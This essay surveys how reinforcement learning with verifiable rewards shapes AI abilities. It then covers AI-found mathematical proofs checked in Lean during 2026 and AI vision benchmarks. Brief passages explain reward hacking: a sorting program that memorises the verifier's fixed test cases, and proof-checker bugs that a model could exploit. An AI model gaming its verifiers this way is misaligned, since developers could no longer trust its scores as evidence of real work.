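Working out where a photograph was taken requires recognizing vegetation, road markings and house styles, and nobody could write down all the rules. But many photographs carry the coordinates of where they were taken, so a program can measure how far off each guess is. Similarly, finding a protein's shape in a laboratory can take months, but once the result is in a database, a program can compare any number of predictions with it. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from such a database and in 2020 reached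 an accuracy close to that of laboratory methods. It learned directly from known shapes, without needing reinforcement learning, and Karpathy's rule allows for both kinds of training.

GRPO has no special connection with logic. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a network to recognise handwritten digits, a perception task very different from theorem-proving. The network received a reward of 1 for naming the right digit.

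Software engineering is an example of a formal task that is slow to check. Guo and colleagues reported that R1 was not much better than DeepSeek's earlier model at fixing faults in real software. They attributed this to the time that testing takes, which had led them to do little reinforcement learning on such tasks. R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of this skill. Later in 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 81%, according to Hu and colleagues, so the lag did not last. Karpathy's rule would predict this gain if developers found faster ways to run the tests, though other improvements surely helped too.

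Informal proofs are harder to mark than numerical answers because a reader has to judge every step. A model can learn to reach the right number by a bad argument, and a verifier that checks only the number will reward it. A computer can check a proof that has been translated into Lean, but the translation takes extra work.

The weak point in Karpathy's rule is the word "verify", because an answer can be checkable in principle but impractical to check during training. O'Reilly warns that verification may turn out to be harder than training the models. Its example is the software developer Tim Bray, who read an AI-generated biography of himself on the website Grokipedia and found many subtle errors that only he would notice. Bray can easily verify each fact, but a training run that needs millions of answers marked can't practically rely on checks like his.

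### Does the training add ability?

R1-Zero's jump from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that training taught it to solve problems the base model couldn't, or that training made it reliably solve problems the base model could already solve occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, then

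pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of about 92%.

The models trained with RLVR beat their base models on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, one base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The same pattern held for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain it. Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on 25 school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

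Training can raise a model's average score while making it unable to solve some problems it could solve before. Suppose it solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. If training changes these to 90% and zero, its average on one attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%, but it can no longer solve B. The advantage formula makes this quite likely. Most groups of eight attempts at B contain no success and so provide no training signal, while training on A keeps changing the weights that B's rare solutions depend on. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the same explanation, and suggests keeping the model close to its original behaviour on problems it rarely solves.

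*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, reported the opposite result. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it shows that much longer training can enlarge the set of problems a model can solve, especially in areas where the base model is weak.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) studied a family of programming puzzles that the base model had never solved, so ordinary RLVR had no correct solutions to reinforce. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. Eight failed programs that pass different numbers of tests get different rewards, so the advantages are no longer all zero. The researchers then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. After that it found the key strategy, and its success rate rose to nearly 100%. It is hard to see how training could have done this just by making a familiar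 answer more frequent.

The results conflict partly because nobody knows exactly what most base models were trained on. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems. The pretraining problems took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length made the models more reliable but didn't increase what they could solve in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations increased it by up to 42%, and also helped with problems of up to 20 operations. Problems with 17 to 20 operations were too hard to be much use for training. An answer counted as right only if every step was right, so the gains didn't come from lucky guesses.

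They also varied the subject of the problems, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning could extend the model's skills to a subject if as little as 1% of the pretraining text covered it, but not if almost none did. This suggests that RLVR needs some prior knowledge of a subject to build on, but only a little.

Two studies from 2026 found that ordinary mathematics training produced both gains and losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them during training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average accuracy on one attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% across two hard tests, while pass@256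 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. They did not subtract a group average, so each wrong attempt counted as −1 and the model could learn from eight failures by moving away from what it had just tried. Their evidence has a gap, because failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt will fail all 256 about 77% of the time.

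Nguyen and colleagues found that training on hard problems alone slightly increased the share of problems a small model could solve within 128 attempts on an Olympiad-level test, from 68.8% to 69.9%. Training on easy problems reduced it to 66.4%. With four times as much training, the model kept improving on problems that the base model had never solved, but it forgot easier ones and got worse overall. This could reconcile the findings of Yue and colleagues with those of *ProRL*, because a base model that is weak in a subject has little to forget.

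Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied a small model as it trained on school arithmetic. They planted mistakes in its working and tested how well a simple classifier could detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifier did about equally well at all 13 stages of training, so the model apparently did not come to represent mistakes more clearly. But the model's accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, and such a small improvement may not require much internal change.

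The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its success on each step to 95%, it will complete the proof about 36% of the time. The base model could already do every step, so in one sense the training only sharpened existing skills, but the model now regularly proves a theorem that it almost never proved before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates new abilities in roughly this way, by improving simple skills until the model can combine them.

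This seems the best reading of the evidence, although all of it comes from models far smaller than the leading ones. The proofs that leading systems found in 2026 were new, so the systems' training text can't have contained them. For predicting capability profiles, whether an ability was latent matters less than whether pretraining supplied enough pieces of it for the model to practise with. RLVR should therefore produce its greatest strengths where people have written a lot and a machine can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming.

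### How far the gains carry over

RLVR can make a model's capability profile more uneven if practice in one subject, such as mathematics, doesn't improve the model in others. Hu and colleagues tested whether it does by comparing 18 models with their versions from before RLVR. On average, the models improved by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects they had trained on and got worse by 3.19 points in other subjects. One 7-billion-parameter model trained on programming gained about 30 points in that subject and lost about 23 elsewhere.

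These models differed in many ways, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each. One copy trained on mathematics, one on programming, and one on subjects such as law and medicine. Training on mathematics helped with programming and vice versa, but neither reliably helped with law, finance or medicine. Surprisingly, training on the less structured subjects helped somewhat with mathematics and programming.

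Other studies are more encouraging. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) trained a model to use code on mathematics problems, and the model also improved at questions in physics, biology, business and philosophy. The researchers think it had learned a general habit of using tools. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) found that training two small models on mathematics also improved their results on tests of general logic and programming. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that models that had learned mathematics by reinforcement learning did much better at other tasks than models that had learned it by copying worked solutions. The models that copied solutions often lost other skills.

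The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement. A philosophy question with a known answer is more like a mathematics problem than like writing a philosophy essay. Even between formal subjects, training in one doesn't always help with another. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that practice on logic puzzles helped with mathematics but not with programming. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, programming and science benefited from practice in other subjects, while logic puzzles, simulation and reading tables improved mainly when the model practised those tasks themselves. It attributes this difference to the deep knowledge of the first three that the model had already gained in pretraining.

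Models seem to learn formal reasoning as a collection of related skills, some of which are useful elsewhere. If it were a single skill that came naturally to them, practice at one kind should help with all the others. DeepSeek's records from developing R1 are more consistent with a collection of skills. One stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%. On two tests of general helpfulness, one score rose by about six points and the other fell by about four.

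### Flawed verifiers and developers' choices

Training rewards any answer the verifier accepts, even if it isn't what the developer wanted. For example, if a model is learning to write a sorting program and the verifier tests the program on the same three lists every time, a program that stores the three sorted lists and prints the right one will get full marks. Researchers call this reward hacking, and more training makes it worse because it reinforces any trick that works.

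Guo and colleagues used fixed rules to grade R1-Zero's reasoning because they had found that neural networks are easier to fool as graders. They had no such rules for R1's general conversation, so they had to use a reward model. They used it only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps because longer training led to reward hacking. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, checking the reasoning steps as well as the final answer reduced the problem, but that requires a verifier that can read the reasoning.

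Flawed verifiers can also make progress look greater than it is. Mathematics verifiers often look for the final answer inside a box, and base models don't always put it in the right one. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box, the base model's scores rose on every test. They concluded that some of the early gains from RLVR come from learning to present an answer.

Developers also decide what a model is trained on. Karpathy extended his thesis to cover this in April 2026 at Sequoia's conference *AI Ascent 2026*. He wanted to explain why the same model can reorganise 100,000 lines of code and yet advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, when the car has to be there too. In his account of the talk, reproduced on the site traeai, he says that companies choose tasks for reinforcement learning by how much revenue they expect, as well as by verifiability. Dubach,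 in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, reports Karpathy's example of chess, which GPT-4 played better than its predecessor because OpenAI had put more chess into its training data.

The two causes are hard to separate because companies prefer to train on tasks they can check. The most useful cases are tasks that are easy to check but that few customers would pay for. A program can generate and mark any number of puzzles about tracking variables or rotating objects, so both tasks meet Karpathy's three conditions. Models have done badly at both, even though tracking variables is purely formal. These skills may be unusually hard for neural networks to learn, or companies may have had little reason to teach them.

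## Mathematics and proof by AI systems in 2026

Companies have much more reason to train models on mathematics than on puzzles about rotating objects, because proving a famous theorem brings excellent publicity. During 2026, AI systems moved from contest problems to questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades, and in one case for more than 160 years.

AI systems have produced proofs by two routes. In the formal route, a neural network proposes steps and another program checks every one. In the informal route, a language model writes a proof in ordinary language, and someone has to read it and judge whether it is right. Only the informal route requires the network itself to be exact, because the formal route leaves the exact work to the checker.

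### Networks that propose and programs that check

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which spent most of its running time on logic in the hardware tests, is a simple example of the formal approach. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop between a language model and a symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules of geometry. The loop can be used to prove, for example, that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C.

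1. The engine derives everything it can from AB = AC, but doesn't reach the goal.
2. The language model suggests adding a point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine tries again. Triangles ABD and ACD now have matching sides, so they are congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal.
4. If that had failed, the model would have suggested another point.

AlphaGeometry combines a rule-based engine with a language model. The engine deduces what follows from a diagram, but its rules do not determine which of the infinitely many possible points is worth adding. The language model chooses points to add, and was trained to do so on 100 million program-generated proofs. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program.

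For the rest of mathematics, the checker is usually a proof assistant. It checks a proof all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Thomas Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Here is a very short proof in Lean:

```
theorem even_sum (r s : Nat) : 2 * r + 2 * s = 2 * (r + s) := by
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

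An even number is twice some whole number, so the first line states that two even numbers, 2r and 2s, add up to another even number, 2(r + s). The second line proves this by rewriting the statement with Nat.mul_add, a theorem in Lean's library that a(b + c) = ab + ac. The right-hand side becomes 2r + 2s, which matches the left, so Lean accepts the proof. If the first line had ended in 2 * (r * s), Lean would have reported an error.

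DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean. Its network proposes a next line based on what remains to be proved, and Lean either rejects the line or shows what is left to prove. The system searches through many such lines, much as a chess program searches through moves, and training makes the network more likely to propose steps like those in successful proofs. When a problem is very hard, AlphaProof also generates variants of it and trains on those first.

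In 2024, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. But people had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

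### Proofs in ordinary language

A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal score by the informal route. They read the 2025 problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit and without a proof assistant. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points. The contest's markers graded Google's proofs, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. In the same month, the start-up Harmonic announced that its system had also solved five problems, with proofs that Lean had checked, so neither route was clearly ahead.

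Olympiad problems need only school mathematics, so results on them are weak evidence of research ability. FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, is closer to research. Specialists write original problems for it, each with an answer a program can check, such as a number, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last remaining problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). However, FrontierMath checks only final answers, and most research mathematics consists of proofs.

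On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted more than 700 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on more than 370 mathematical problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about one in eleven, a very high rate for problems of this sort, though far from solving every problem it was given.

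In *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard reports that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Retraction Watch reported in October that OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts a day after posting them because of a sign error. People commonly make sign errors too, and a proof assistant will catch one if someone translates the faulty step into its language.

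By the end of the year, the largest results usually combined informal discovery with a formal check. In December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which concerns number systems where a number can factorise in more than one way. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors can be broken down further. A system's class group measures how far it is from having unique factorisation, and the conjecture predicts how often each class group occurs. Radar Digital's December report on the proof describes a team of AI agents using an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A computer checked the main theorems.

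### How two of the proofs were found

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis needed very little human help. Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October. It wrote 14 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels, with no human input. The company's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. By the time the paper appeared on 27 October, there was also a Lean version. According to the website that hosts the paper, humans understand "some parts" of it.

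OpenAI had announced its own refutation a day earlier. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time. Ignoring less important factors, it is 2 to the power of

O(n · log log n / √(log n)),

where n is the number of variables. The hypothesis said that the exponent had to be at least cn for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's exponent eventually drops below any such line because log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero, but it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is still 0.97 for a million variables and 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables.

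OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper does. Szeider checked the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result with this weaker bound. The difference suggests that the model discovered the algorithm using ordinary mathematics and that the Lean proof came afterwards, since a proof built in Lean from the start would presumably have matched the paper.

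A human expert was much more involved in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It implies that a certain smooth formula for the number of primes below x is never wrong by much more than √x. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by only 38,263, well under √x, which is a million here.

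Mathematicians proved a similar statement long ago for number systems built from polynomials. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, counts points using the zeros of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting a double zero twice, a triple zero three times, and so on. So if you can build a polynomial of degree d with a zero of multiplicity m at every point you want to count, there are at most d/m points. This argument is difficult to adapt to whole numbers because they have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero.

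Alpöge guided the work towards a setting where a substitute might exist. He and Claude tried chaining together theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, so that each link would substitute for one more repetition. Claude suggested a chain about √x links long, which amazed Alpöge. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated guide to the code, lists these chains among the tools for the proof's one hard estimate. The rest of the proof uses better-understood methods to get from that estimate to the hypothesis.

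Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine, which contrasted these months of expert guidance with OpenAI's single prompts. Claude and Alpöge had formalised the whole argument before he announced it. The written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which nobody was going to read, so he released only the Lean code. The code is 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code people have written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

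### What the checkers establish

Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that Lean is a far stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. It can still go wrong in a few places, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers dealt with each of them in about a day. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

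- The formal statement might not say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib.
- The code might not compile. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
- The code might prove a different theorem, for instance by quietly changing a definition. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match.
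- The checker might have a bug that lets a false proof through. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, all accepted the proof.

The last possibility would also allow reward hacking. Joachim Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that a short spike of discoveries followed. He had never seen an AI agent exploit one without being told to try. Still, he wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof as long as set theory is sound. It was one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof.

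A valid Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the written proof beside it is right. Torres cites an October paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof for its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem didn't correspond to the written one. The problem asks whether a smoothly flowing fluid can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. When a model can't translate a step of a written argument into Lean, it may prove the result a different way. The theorem is then true, but readers of the written version may be learning an argument that nobody has checked.

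Some mathematicians have started to wait for Lean to check their proofs before they publish. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on fluid equations with Alpöge, released three results in September but held back a fourth because its Lean check hadn't finished. Earlier Lean projects took teams of volunteers, so the wait would once have been very long.

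### Formal reasoning or disciplined intuition

AI systems produce correct formal proofs on a scale that no human team could match. This could be a sign that they are strong at formal reasoning, but one could also say that they are strong at mathematical intuition, meaning a sense of which ideas are likely to work, and that proof checkers supply the rigour.

The intuition reading got early support from a 2025 study in which Epoch AI asked fourteen mathematicians to examine 29 records of o3-mini-high, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, working on FrontierMath problems. One called it a "vibes-based inductive reasoner", which is close to the opposite of what people expected from a reasoning machine. The model had vast knowledge, tried quick experiments and spotted patterns, but its language was imprecise and about 75% of the records contained made-up material, often a misremembered term or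 formula. In one case it guessed a correct general rule and used it to get the right answer without trying to prove it.

It was also a weak model by today's standards, solving 13 of the 29 problems. The mathematicians mainly complained that it lacked creativity and deep understanding. One compared it to a keen graduate student who can name-drop many results but mostly repeats what they have read. It is hard to make the same complaint about models that refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis unaided.

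The comment about informality has held up better. As far as Alpöge has described it, the search for the Riemann proof proceeded by analogy, on the idea that a technique that worked for one object might work for another that behaved similarly. A formal system has no rule for inferring from that kind of resemblance. Claude made its suggestion about √x links before anyone could prove that such a chain would work.

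A perfect Lean file also doesn't show that the model that wrote it reasons perfectly. The Riemann proof has 175,187 modules, or files. If a model got each one right 99.99% of the time with no checker, its chance of getting them all right would be about 1 in 40 million. With a checker, a much less reliable model can still succeed. A model that gets a step right only 30% of the time has about a 97% chance of getting it right at least once in ten independent attempts, and Lean will identify the attempt that worked.

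This argument has limits, because a checker can't help a model that never produces a correct step. Someone also has to divide the proof into pieces small enough to prove, and Claude did much of that. In 2022, Fortnow wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs and verifying them. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he admits that he failed to imagine AI models finding the proofs themselves within five years.

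Models can also do careful deduction without Lean. They wrote the gold-medal proofs of 2025 without a proof assistant, and human markers accepted five out of six. Models can also usefully criticize other people's proofs. On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had contacted him about problems in the proof that AI models had helped them find.

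Neither reading is quite right, but the second explains more about the largest results. The models contribute good guesses and extensive technical knowledge, and they are careful enough to turn a guess into thousands of smaller claims that are mostly true. The near-certainty that the results are correct comes from a conventional program. A full audit of the about 400 October manuscripts that came without Lean code would be a good test of how careful the models are on their own. The three withdrawals in a day give only a lower limit on the number of faulty papers.

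Human mathematicians divide the work in much the same way, except that they often do the checking themselves. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow remembers spending many hours as a graduate student checking every step of a difficult proof. When he started to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead, and Fortnow writes that he "had nothing". Checking a proof and understanding why it works are separate skills in people, and there is no reason to expect otherwise in machines.

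### Choosing problems and building theories

Buckmaster called September's results "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote this remark in *After Math* before asking whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. The comparison is limited because the rules of logic don't determine which theorems are worth proving in the way that the rules of chess determine what counts as winning.

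People chose the questions behind all the famous results of 2026. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture from the 1980s, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis from 1999. OpenAI gave its model a list of problems. As evidence that AI systems can't choose problems well, this is weaker than it seems, because a company that wants to impress mathematicians will aim at problems they already care about, and million-dollar prizes are awarded for answering established questions.

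Mathematicians disagree about whether AI systems come up with new ideas. Fortnow has given up predicting which problem will be solved next, but he still believes that P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own. The problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The work on fluids gives his view some support. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) described Alpöge and Buckmaster's September results as an achievement that pushed an existing approach further. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed that approach, which repeatedly adds small, rapid ripples to a flow and lets the slower motion amplify them.

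The Riemann proof is better evidence for the other side. It combines theorems in a way that experts hadn't, even though they had the same theorems available. This weakens the explanation a sceptic could give, that the proof came from wide reading, although it does draw on most of the number theory of the past fifty years, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites from *Quanta*. The Lean and Mathlib communities refer to the proof's "new ideas", and two other number theorists discussed in *Scientific American* what those ideas might open up. Alpöge and Claude worked together so closely that it is difficult to say how many of the ideas were Claude's. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is clearer evidence because Anthropic's model found the core algorithm without human input.

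People also have to be able to understand and use a theory, and AI systems have done much less toward this. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three results from 20 November by how "digested" they are. All three relied heavily on AI and come from Alpöge, two with Buckmaster and one of those also with Matei Coiculescu.

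| Result | Written proof | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| The Euler equations for a fluid without friction can produce infinite speeds | Readable | Yes |
| The Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, can do so too | Strategy broadly clear, but needs a proper write-up | Yes |
| The generalised Riemann hypothesis | None released | Yes, 17 million lines |

The second result is stronger than the one OpenAI announced in September, and Tao notes that it, too, follows one of the paths experts expected. The method is to build an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact one lies nearby.

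For now, people do much of the work of understanding and simplifying AI-generated proofs. Within days of OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs with weaker bounds. OpenAI is also studying its proof with three complexity theorists, including Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data". That description is fair but odd for proofs, which have traditionally been the finished product.

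Poor exposition might be temporary. Fortnow finds that Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's unreleased model, though Claude may not be as good at finding them, so the two skills can improve separately. He also notes that early versions of human proofs are often badly written. Learning to choose problems and build theories may take longer, because no program can score the results. Lean can check a proof in minutes or hours, but a new definition or conjecture proves valuable only if other mathematicians still use it years later.

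## Perception and physical skill

Once a person has labelled a photograph, a program can easily score an answer to "Is there a cat in this photograph?", whereas no program can score a new mathematical theory. Vision researchers made little use of this for decades, because most of them were trying to write rules for seeing. In *The Summer Vision Project*, Seymour Papert (1966) of MIT planned for students to build much of a visual system in one summer, ending with a program that could name the objects in front of it. Programs could not reliably identify everyday objects until nearly fifty years later.

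### Why rules failed and learning worked

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each pixel. A program can't apply a rule such as "cats have two pointed ears" until it has found the ears, and the edge of an ear may be fainter than the stripes on the sofa behind it. If the cat moves an inch or someone switches on a lamp, most of the numbers change. Some cats have folded ears, and others have their heads hidden. Each exception needs another rule and a way for the program to tell when it applies.

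Edge detection was the part that people could program. One method slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image, multiplying each weight by the brightness of the pixel under it and adding the results. A filter whose three rows each have the weights −1, 0 and 1 detects vertical edges. On a patch that is dark on the left (brightness 10) and bright on the right (brightness 200), it gives 3 × (200 − 10) = 570. On a patch of even brightness, it gives 0. By the 2000s, most vision programs combined such hand-designed features with a learning program, which learned from labelled photographs which combinations of features indicated a cat.

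AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, learned the features as well. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) describe it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They entered it in a contest where programs had to identify which of 1,000 kinds of object a photograph showed, with five guesses allowed. AlexNet was wrong 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. AlexNet's result averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had trained on extra photographs. Without those two, the error rate was 16.4%, still low enough to win easily.

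AlexNet's first layer learned filters for edges and patches of colour, much like the ones engineers had written by hand. Its later layers combined these filters to detect more complicated patterns, which nobody had known how to write detectors for.

Yann LeCun's group had already used a network of the same basic design to read handwritten postcodes in 1989. The labelled photographs came from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li's team had released in 2009 after paying tens of thousands of online workers to sort images. The contest supplied 1.2 million of these photographs for training. One network took five to six days to train on two GPUs made for video games. Krizhevsky and his colleagues added some newer techniques, including one to stop the network from memorising its training images. But they expected their results to improve with nothing more than faster GPUs and bigger datasets,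 and they were right. By 2015, the best error rate had fallen to 3.6%.

Object recognition was hard for digital computers because they lacked data and computing power, not because the task was inherently unsuited to them. The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks, because the usually cited human error rate of 5.1% comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, who labelled 1,500 of the images after practising on 500. More than a hundred of the categories are breeds of dog, which most people never learn to tell apart.

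Recognising objects is also only part of seeing. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat to give it an elephant's skin. People called it a cat, but a standard network called it an elephant. The network had learned to rely on texture, which is usually enough to identify an animal in an ordinary photograph but requires little knowledge of where one shape ends and another begins.

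### How an image becomes tokens

A vision-language model is a language model that can also take images as input. A typical design handles an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels like this:

1. The software cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches.
2. A second network, the vision encoder, turns each patch into a list of numbers and passes information between patches. It has usually learned to do this from images with captions.
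3. The software merges each block of four neighbouring patches into one token, leaving 1,024 tokens.
4. The language model processes these tokens together with the tokens of the user's question.

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that accepts up to 256,000 tokens of mixed text, images and video. That is enough for about 250 images of roughly 1,000 tokens each.

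Each of the 1,024 tokens stands for 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. In Alibaba's newer Qwen3.8-27B, a token is a list of 5,120 numbers, so there is room in principle for every detail. Some detail is lost earlier, when software shrinks a large image to save computation. A bigger problem is that captions rarely mention fine detail. A caption might say "a kitchen clock" without giving the angle of the hour hand, so training on such captions does little to make that angle easy to find in the encoder's output. In many designs, the encoder also processes the image without any information from the question, so it can't examine the relevant part more closely.

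### Simple drawings and clocks

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested four leading models on BlindTest, a test made up of drawings of lines, circles and squares. Drawings this plain give a model no context from which to guess the answer, as *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) explains.

| Task | Guessing | Average of four models | Best model |
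|---|---|---|---|
| Do two circles touch or overlap? | 50.0% | 86.7% | 93.6% |
| Which letter of a word has a ring around it? | 5.8% | 79.4% | 87.9% |
| How many times do two lines cross? | 33.3% | 56.8% | 75.4% |
| How many coloured paths join two stations? | 33.3% | 48.9% | 58.2% |
| How many rows and columns does a grid have? | 4.6% | 47.4% | 74.3% |
| How many overlapping circles are there? | 20.0% | 39.4% | 66.5% |

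The researchers assumed that people would get almost all of these right, but didn't measure it. The models did far better when the shapes were well apart, with some reaching nearly 100%. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than ordinary ones.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues then looked for where the models lost the information. They trained a very simple classifier on the outputs of the vision encoders in two small open models, and it was at least 99.47% accurate on the circle and line-crossing tasks. The encoders had therefore kept the necessary detail, but the language models couldn't turn it into a correct answer. This is good evidence for these two models and tasks, but other models may lose detail elsewhere.

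Reading clocks was even harder for models. ClockBench tests them on clock faces of varied design, some showing impossible times. When it appeared in 2025, people got 89.1% right and the best model 13.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. By April 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 50.6%, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index, as reported in *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026). That is a poor score for a skill that schools teach to seven-year-olds, though newer models may well do better.

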